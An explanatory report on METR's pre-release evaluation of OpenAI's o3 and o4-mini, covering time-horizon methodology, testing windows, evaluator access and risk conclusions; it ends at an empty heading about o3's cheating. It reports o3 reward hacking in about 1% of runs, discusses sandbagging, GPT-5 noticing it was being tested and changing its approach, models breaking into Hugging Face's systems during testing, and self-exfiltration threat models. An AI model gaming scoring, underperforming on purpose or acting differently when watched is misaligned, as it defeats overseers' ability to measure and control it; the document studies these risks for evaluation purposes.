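# METR's Preliminary Evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (April 2025)

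## How METR tested the models

METR, a US research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, evaluated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in the weeks before their release on 16 April 2025. It found them more capable of working on their own than any other public model, and estimated that o3 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled human an hour and a half. It also caught o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts. METR did not think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk from o3.

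METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. Donations pay for most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

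o3 and the smaller o4-mini are reasoning models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to make them write a long chain of thought before they answer. In this text, the model works through the problem, tries different approaches and corrects mistakes. Both models can browse the web, run Python code and analyse images while they reason.

A developer has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe, and an outside group with its own tests can check that judgement. If the group tests the model before release, a worrying result can still change the safeguards or delay the launch. METR had early access to o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI (2025) described in the models' system card, the document in which it reports safety tests of a model at release. Two other outside firms also had early access, Apollo Research to look for deception and Pattern Labs to test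 hacking skills, as did the US and UK governments' AI institutes. METR tested "autonomous capabilities", meaning how much a model can get done on a computer without help. The concern is that a system able to carry out long projects alone might also develop weapons or copy itself beyond human control.

METR wrote a full report on the evaluation. This account is based on OpenAI's summary in the system card, METR's later publications and independent coverage.

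### The tasks and the human times

OpenAI wrote that METR followed the method of its recent paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). Kwa and colleagues argue that a benchmark score, such as 60%, tells you very little about what a model could do in the real world, and they propose measuring ability in human time instead. They took tasks of very different lengths, measured how long skilled people need for each, and looked for the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon.

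The paper's 170 tasks came from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Time a skilled human needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short software tasks (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, given sample files (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Write fast code for one mathematical operation on a graphics chip |

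Most of the tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. Every task can be done by typing text into a command line. The designers aimed for realistic jobs that a professional with a few years' experience could finish, rather than tasks that were as hard as possible for AI.

RE-Bench is a small set of difficult AI research engineering problems. In one, the agent has to turn GPT-2, an old and weak language model, into a good chatbot. In another, it has to predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller experiments. The problems are open-ended, so a better score is always possible. The human comparison is unusually solid for tasks this long. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

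METR wrote the short tasks so that it could place models as weak as GPT-2 on the same scale. These tasks matter little for o3 and o4-mini. Kwa and colleagues list no scores on them for either model, and the other models from 2024 and 2025 in the paper got at least 98% of them right. The system card mentions an "updated test suite", so o3 may have faced a somewhat different set of tasks from the one in the table.

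METR timed the tasks by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them. These professionals had about five years' experience on average and worked in the same computer environment as the models. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. In total, they made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. Researchers estimated times for the 21 HCAST tasks that had no human time.

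A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour (the square root of 30 × 120), whereas an ordinary average would give 75 minutes. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours instead.

Dropping the failed attempts is a debatable choice. Many people failed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as lacking the right background or giving up early because the pay scheme made it sensible to move on. But if only the people who found a task easy finish it, the task looks shorter than it is, and the models look weaker than they are. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this bias and expected it to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the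 analysis accounting for the failures, and the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

### Running and scoring the models

A language model on its own only produces text, so METR places it in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it work on a task over many steps. In the paper's basic scaffold, the model writes a command, and the software runs it and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. OpenAI's earlier model o1 struggled to use tools in this setup, so METR gave it a more elaborate scaffold that generated six possible commands at each step, had the model rate them, and ran the best one. The paper's list of scaffolds doesn't mention o3 or o4-mini.

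The choice of scaffold affects the result. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on tuning the setup for o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Code in the task environment scored every attempt, and METR converted the score to a pass or a fail. On HCAST, the passing score was the target that human participants had been trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. That threshold may be slightly high, because those people could use AI tools.

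A model can get a high score on an automatically scored task by exploiting the scoring or the task setup instead of solving the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. In the April 2025 evaluation, METR scored successful hacks as zero. OpenAI's summary includes that rule but does not describe how METR searched for hacks.

METR later described its routine much more fully in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updated through 2026, but the April 2025 evaluation may not have followed the same steps. In the later routine, staff first learn how a new model behaves and choose a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several people review the findings before anyone changes a score. Staff also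 check that the model was allowed enough text to work with. The roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair.

Some of this probably resembles what METR did in its 15 days of testing o3, but the tools and tasks have since changed. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved from its own testing platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute built, and enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also rewrote or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to hack. It is therefore clear only that in April 2025 METR used the paper's method with an updated set of tasks and scored hacks as zero.

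### From passes and fails to a time horizon

At this point the team has a length for every task and a success rate for each model on it. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Two numbers describe each model. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the formula gives one half. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the pair of values that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives similar tasks less weight so that a large family of near-identical puzzles cannot dominate the fit. For example, each task in a family of four gets half the normal weight.

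For a model with a horizon of 90 minutes, a four-hour task is 240/90, or about 2.67, times as long as the horizon. If β is 1, a value chosen here for illustration, the model's chance of success on that task is 1/(1 + 2.67), or about 27%. Its chance on an eight-hour task is about 16%.

The formula also gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). With β at 1, this 80% horizon is a quarter of the 90-minute 50% horizon, or 22.5 minutes. A steeper curve narrows the gap. With β at 2, the 80% horizon would be 45 minutes, and the model's chance of success on the four-hour task would be only about 12%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a β of 1 or a little below is realistic.

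The value of h is not very precise. METR calculates the error by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time, and the range has historically been about a factor of two in either direction. The human times used to measure task length are also noisy. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. It did this analysis after discovering a mistake in its curve fitting. Until 3 March 2026, and so at the time of the o3 evaluation, the procedure penalised steep curves and made all curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of the newest models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

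Human time may also not be a good measure of task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

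### What a time horizon does not mean

A 90-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, which is a measure of their difficulty. The most common misreading is that the model can work alone for 90 minutes. A model that succeeds is usually several times faster than the person was. Its chance of success also differs between 90-minute tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, a later OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them and never solved another third, and its results varied from run to run only on the rest.

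The human times used for comparison are also those of a skilled person who is new to the project. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and were well below what the maintainers' times predicted. A 90-minute horizon is therefore closer to 90 minutes of a new freelancer's work than to 90 minutes of an experienced employee's.

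About nine months after publication, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The same author warned against using the horizon as a rule for what to delegate, since some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

Even within software, the tasks are cleaner than real work. They come with clear instructions, a program can mark them, few penalize a single mistake, and none involve other people. Kwa and colleagues rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage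 points. Over time, though, models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

METR has since tried to measure messier work directly. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

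## How long the testers had, and the reports of rushed testing

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but only days with the newest models, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

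The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One person who knew about the testing of o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeated that remark, along with a claim that testers of GPT-4 discovered dangerous capabilities two months into their work. If that is true, a test lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

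Some of the criticism was about what OpenAI tested. The company had promised to check how dangerous its models could become if someone adapted them for misuse, for example to help make a biological weapon. This check involves fine-tuning a model (training it further) on custom, specialised datasets, and it requires outside experts. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-4o, but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

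A former technical employee also objected to testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. If training continues after the test, the public gets a model that nobody tested in exactly that form, which the former employee called bad practice.

OpenAI rejected the criticism. It said that automating some of the tests had made them faster, and that it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and put safeguards in place. It also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI added that no agreed standard required procedures such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and was open about its methods.

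The system card for o3 and o4-mini, published five days later, partly addresses this. OpenAI tested "helpful-only" versions of both models, trained to answer even unsafe requests. On questions about creating biological threats, these versions scored above 20% at every stage of the process, while the versions meant for release consistently refused to help with operational planning. But removing refusals only reveals capabilities a model already has, whereas fine-tuning on specialised data could add new ones. The card's biology section doesn't describe any tests of models fine-tuned in this way.

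The card is less clear about checkpoints. OpenAI wrote that outside testers in general received both early checkpoints and the final release candidates, but that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints". In its account of METR's work, OpenAI did not say how much the models changed afterwards, though it ran its own final round of automated tests on the release candidates.

It is hard to address both the complaints about time and those about checkpoints. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly during a four-week test. If the release date is fixed, a longer test has to start on an older checkpoint. To give testers both a long window and the final model, a developer has to delay the release.

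### METR's three weeks

OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote in its own report that the work "was conducted over only three weeks." The blogger miclchen quotes METR's sentence in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date* also gives three weeks. Fifteen working days are three weeks, so both figures may well describe the same period.

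METR's use of the word "only" made clear that it thought the time was short. Less than a week after the newspaper's story, a tester willing to be named had partly supported it. But METR had weeks, while the newspaper's sources described days, and METR made no comparison with earlier models in that sentence.

A time horizon evaluation now typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. With an unreleased model, staff must also set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the connection to it. The fifteen days METR had therefore covered the standard procedure and left little room for anything new. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they usually lack the time to design new tests, build a custom scaffold or repeat runs that went wrong.

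A rushed test is more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them. If a model fails because of a bug in the test setup or a poorly suited scaffold, and nobody has time to fix the problem, the failure counts against the model. Reward hacking has the opposite effect, since a hack that nobody finds counts as a success. METR already had a method and a set of tasks when it received o3, so the short window probably affected the headline figure less than it affected the answers to harder questions, such as whether the model was hiding its abilities.

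### Was testing time shrinking?

METR's own testing periods had been getting longer. The table draws on the system cards and on dates that miclchen compiled from public documents with an AI model's help and spot-checked.

| Model | Release | METR's testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 6 days (3–9 September) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 7 days |
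| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks |

METR had access to the smaller o1-mini for 12 days, twice as long as it had o1-preview. With GPT-4.5, it had time only for what OpenAI (2025) called "quick experiments" in that model's system card. By these standards, the o3 evaluation was one of METR's longer ones.

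That doesn't refute the newspaper, whose sources were comparing the newest models with GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, though it did not state how long each of them had access. For GPT-4o in 2024, outside experts could use early versions about two and a half months before the launch. These experts were red teamers, who try by hand to provoke harmful behaviour. Their work differs from METR's and from that of OpenAI's own staff. The red teamers and the staff could have had less time with newer models even as METR's very short windows grew. It isn't possible to tell from the public record, because for many models nobody has disclosed how long the testing took.

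The evidence that testers were getting less time grew stronger in 2026 and extended beyond OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute received Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. SecureBio had eight days in April 2026 to assess the biological risks of GPT-5.5.

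In July 2026 some testers said they had days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other groups and quickly reached its usage limits, so they could not test for the whole of those days. Heidecke left OpenAI that month, and Gizmodo described the departure as one of many by the company's safety leaders. Around the same time, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that "release cycles have come down greatly", in a memo quoted by the newsletter writer aidatumpoint in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

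### Why METR wants more than tests before release

METR does not think that longer tests just before release would solve the problem. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which it published three months before the o3 launch, argues that a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, so a test in the last weeks before launch comes too late. Testing before sale works for cars and children's toys because they mostly endanger the people who buy them. But thieves could steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, before its release, and employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or while staff are using it, and might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside computers.

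METR therefore wanted companies to forecast their next models' abilities and to test for dangerous ones before staff began using a model widely. It also asked for better protection of model weights, monitoring of internal use, published policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still called tests before release probably necessary, since they can prevent harms such as criminals using a public model for hacking.

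METR repeated the warning in its report on o3, calling such testing "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", a line The Decoder quotes. OpenAI's summary gives a related reason. Outsiders who test a model only after it is fully trained can offer only limited assurance that it is safe, because they don't know whether it is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability) or how much better it would do with better tools and prompts. The system card for GPT-4.5 has the same passage, so the objection to late testing did not arise from anything o3 did.

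Late testing also leaves little time to act on a bad result. METR found no serious risk in GPT-5, but noted that if it had found one, the best time for countermeasures would already have passed, according to OpenAI.

An incident in July 2026 supported part of METR's argument. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the models for safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that public release was no longer "the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad goals could already do damage during training or internal tests.

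How useful a test before release is therefore depends on the danger. It can still prevent outsiders from misusing a model, since most of them get access only at release. But it may come months too late to keep the company from losing control of the model, because that risk begins as soon as the model is able to act.

### What METR could see

Testers need access to a model and information about it as well as time, and Charnock and colleagues argue that none of the three can fully replace another. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find from a model's answers alone, however long the test lasts. But better access can save time. Testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word get less noisy results and need fewer runs.

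METR could run the o3 checkpoints, and OpenAI shared some of its internal test results and some context to help METR interpret its own. METR noticed no sign of deliberate sandbagging in the model's outputs. OpenAI cautioned that sandbagging might not be visible in outputs, and that detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. More time spent looking only at outputs would not have solved that problem.

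Four months later, OpenAI gave METR more access for its evaluation of GPT-5, including the model's reasoning in some of the tests. METR used another AI model to check 789 runs for signs of sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. However, when staff read some of the reasoning, they saw that GPT-5 sometimes identified that it was being tested and even changed its approach as a result.

OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about things METR couldn't observe. It said it had not suppressed relevant abilities in GPT-5 or directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought. It also said it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance, and of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR wrote in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that these answers made it more confident that its measurements were not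 misleading. The answers are useful because they commit the company to specific claims that could later turn out to be false, though METR had to take them largely on trust.

METR had more access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It could use the final version of the model, read its raw chain of thought, and use a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safety restrictions. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire and shared reports of incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. With o3, METR could see misbehaviour only in its own tests. The incident reports let it also learn what GPT-5.6 Sol had done during real work at OpenAI, though it still depended on the company to notice the incidents and pass them on.

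As conditions of this access, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review was only meant to protect confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. The same was also true of GPT-5, according to METR's Lucas Sato. The published GPT-5 report left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report.

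OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on information it had not made public. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still considered the arrangement a big step forward, because both sides could work out how outside evaluations should run before formalizing their relationship.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why testers get short windows and limited access. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but a company that dislikes METR's findings can still refuse to let it test the next model.

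METR has started to examine the companies themselves. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin described how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an "evil Claude" and looking for ways to run AI agents there without permission. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to analyse a developer's internal incidents, assess whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and estimate how much AI is speeding up its research. For this, developers would have to show METR far more than OpenAI did for o3.

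### Rules on outside testing

When OpenAI released o3, no law in the US or the UK required safety tests. Companies had only voluntarily committed to letting government institutes test their models. City AM reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that companies didn't even have to tell the public what their models could do. In July 2026, testing before release still depended on companies choosing to work with outside evaluators, according to Axios.

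The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. The code describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, so METR's window for o3 would have been at least a week too short. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the release, which miclchen found to be the longest documented window among recent models.

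The code is vaguer about access. Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't spell out what "appropriate" means in practice. They read it as probably requiring signatories to provide at least checkpoints, the chain of thought and the model versions with the fewest safety restrictions. Despite the code, some tests were still short in early 2026, when testers had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6.

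A company's own safety staff also need time to interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to disclose how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release. To justify this, it cites the Financial Times story as an example of teams having only hours or days.

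## What METR found about the models' abilities

In the time it had, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. OpenAI reported that the models were more capable than other public models and beat METR's projections from the earlier trend.

The previous leader was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. OpenAI cautioned that the new time horizons were not directly comparable with METR's earlier work because METR had updated its tasks. A table METR published in January 2026 lists both models, with 94 minutes for o3 and 56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In METR's long-run trend, horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a horizon of 56 minutes in late February would have grown to about 67 minutes by mid-April, so o3 was roughly 40% above the trend.

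o3 was reliable only on much shorter tasks. Its 80% horizon was 20 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, who gives the 50% horizon as 92 minutes. Together these two numbers fix the slope of o3's curve (β is about 0.9). The curve then predicts a success rate of about 30% on four-hour tasks and 18% on eight-hour tasks.

### How certain the figures were

METR's 95% interval for o3's time horizon ran from 48 to 165 minutes, and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 28 to 94. The overlap alone doesn't show that METR couldn't tell the two models apart, because each interval mostly reflects how much one model's horizon might change if METR had chosen different tasks, and both models faced largely the same ones. If the suite contained some unusually easy long tasks, for example, both horizons would come out too long, but the ratio between them would change much less.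 METR (2026) therefore considers comparisons between models a bit more precise than the separate intervals.

This rough calculation assumes that the errors in the two models' estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, the probability that o3 really had a longer horizon than Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 88%. If they have a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the probability is about 95%. So o3 was very probably ahead, even though its own horizon could have been anywhere from under an hour to nearly three hours.

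The gap between o3 and o4-mini is too small to support a similar conclusion. o3's time horizon was 20% longer, and METR warns, in its note on the limits of its method, against drawing conclusions from differences of 10% or 20%.

METR also had few tasks near o3's time horizon, which is between one and four hours. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people that long, according to the critical essay *How to game the METR plot*. The human times could also be consistently too high or too low. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals usually differ. Such an error would shift o3 and its rivals together, so it would affect their estimated horizons much more than their ranking.

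### Why o3 looked ordinary on RE-Bench

Readers of METR's report noticed that o3 did worse than some other models on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, even though it had the longest time horizon. Some wondered whether the trend of lengthening horizons was about to break.

Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long, and o3's curve predicts success on fewer than one in five tasks of that length. A model can therefore have the longest horizon and still fail most of the benchmark. But this doesn't explain why models with shorter horizons did better on RE-Bench.

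The RE-Bench ranking might reflect the small number of tasks. The comparison used five tasks, while the time horizon estimate used almost 200. With only five, one or two bad results can change the ranking.

Later results from METR (2026) show that a few tasks can have a large effect on a model's time horizon. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, in 86–100%. When METR left out all publicly available tasks, including all of RE-Bench, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. For most other models the horizon changed by only 5–10%, so o3's RE-Bench results probably had little influence on its horizon.

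One of the testers told readers that o3 and o4-mini had solved some tasks of over an hour on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to zero. These included a few tasks of more than four hours that no earlier model had done well on. This is good evidence that progress had not stalled at tasks of one to four hours, a possibility that RE-Bench alone was too small to rule out.

METR also guessed that the models' training tasks were more like HCAST than RE-Bench. This is plausible, because developers train reasoning models heavily on tasks that a program can score. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that this makes it hard to design automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. If the guess is right, o3's horizon overstates how well it would have handled unfamiliar research problems. METR also scored successful cheating as zero, which may have lowered o3's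 RE-Bench result too.

The small sample is probably enough to explain the ranking. The similarity to training tasks matters more for interpreting the time horizon, but its effect couldn't be determined from the April results.

### The January 2026 re-measurement

In January 2026 METR re-estimated o3's horizon on its enlarged suite of 228 tasks and got 121 minutes, with an interval of 74 to 201 minutes. That is 29% higher than the first estimate but well within the first interval. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose by only 7%, to 60 minutes, so o3's horizon was now twice as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, up from 1.7 times.

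METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human completion times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

To separate the effect of the new tasks from that of its move from Vivaria to Inspect, METR ran o3 on the old and new tasks in both systems:

| o3's 50% horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
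| Old tasks | 94 minutes (49–171) | 78 minutes (39–150) |
| New tasks | 116 minutes (72–192) | 119 minutes (73–201) |

Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% with the old tasks and made almost no difference with the new ones. The new tasks raised the horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect, so the increase came from the tasks, not the new software. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. They also lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

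The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 probably had little effect on o3's 50% horizon. It made the 50% horizons of strong models too long and those of weak models too short, but it affected models in between less, and o3 was by then somewhere in the middle. It also made 80% horizons too short in general, so o3's 80% horizon of 20 minutes may be slightly low. METR also checked the effect of errors in the human task times and found no substantial change in the 50% horizon of any model before Claude Opus 4.5.

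### Whether o3 marked a faster trend

METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Since 2024 they have doubled every 109 days on the old tasks, or every 89 days on the new ones. Over a year, a horizon grows 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, tenfold if it doubles every 109 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

o3 alone could not have shown that progress had sped up. The lower end of its interval, 48 minutes, was well below the 67 minutes that the old pace would have predicted. Four months later, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, against 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible, such as an eight-hour horizon by August.

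The models that followed provide stronger evidence. The table gives METR's estimates on the new tasks. METR made all but the last of these estimates before the March correction, so those for the later models may be somewhat high.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
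| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

If the longest time horizon had doubled every 196 days from o3's two hours, it would have reached between five and six hours by February 2026. Doubling every 109 days would have brought it to about 13 hours, much closer to the estimate for Opus 4.6. That estimate is very uncertain, though, and other reasonable analyses of the same results give seven or eight hours.

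In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally either. But she thought progress was outpacing her January forecasts, when her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours.

The choice of tasks could exaggerate the acceleration. Most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so if METR consistently misjudged them, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes probably made some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet look more impressive than it was. The flat stretch doesn't affect the results for o3 and later models, whose horizons were already past it. ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%.

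It therefore seems likely that progress sped up and that o3 was an early sign of it. The faster trend began before o3, though, since METR measures it from 2024.

METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that even its enlarged task suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so it gave little information about where such a model would start to fail.

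*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in METR's November 2026 update, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 20 times o3's two hours, although the tasks were different. The models still did worse on work that calls for judgment. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

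### What METR and OpenAI concluded about risk

METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it thought they showed the need for more robust and comprehensive model evaluations.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the company's own test results and decided that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. The threshold is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do about them. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High". METR's work is most relevant to AI self-improvement, since a model has to be able to do research engineering before it can speed up the development of its successors.

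Apollo Research also thought it unlikely that either model would cause a catastrophe by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. It warned that without proper monitoring, the models could cause smaller harms. For example, a model might mislead its user about a mistake, resulting in faulty code.

The measured abilities support these conclusions, even allowing for the uncertainty in the time horizon. At the top of the January 2026 interval, o3 would have succeeded only half the time on tasks of 3 hours 21 minutes. It would probably have to complete many such tasks in a row to copy itself to outside computers and stay beyond human control, or to run a long research project alone. If a project needed five steps and o3 had a 50% chance at each, with no way to recover from a failure, it would finish about 3% of the time.

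But this reasoning assumes that o3 wasn't sandbagging and that better tools would not have helped it much.

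## How o3 cheated on the tests

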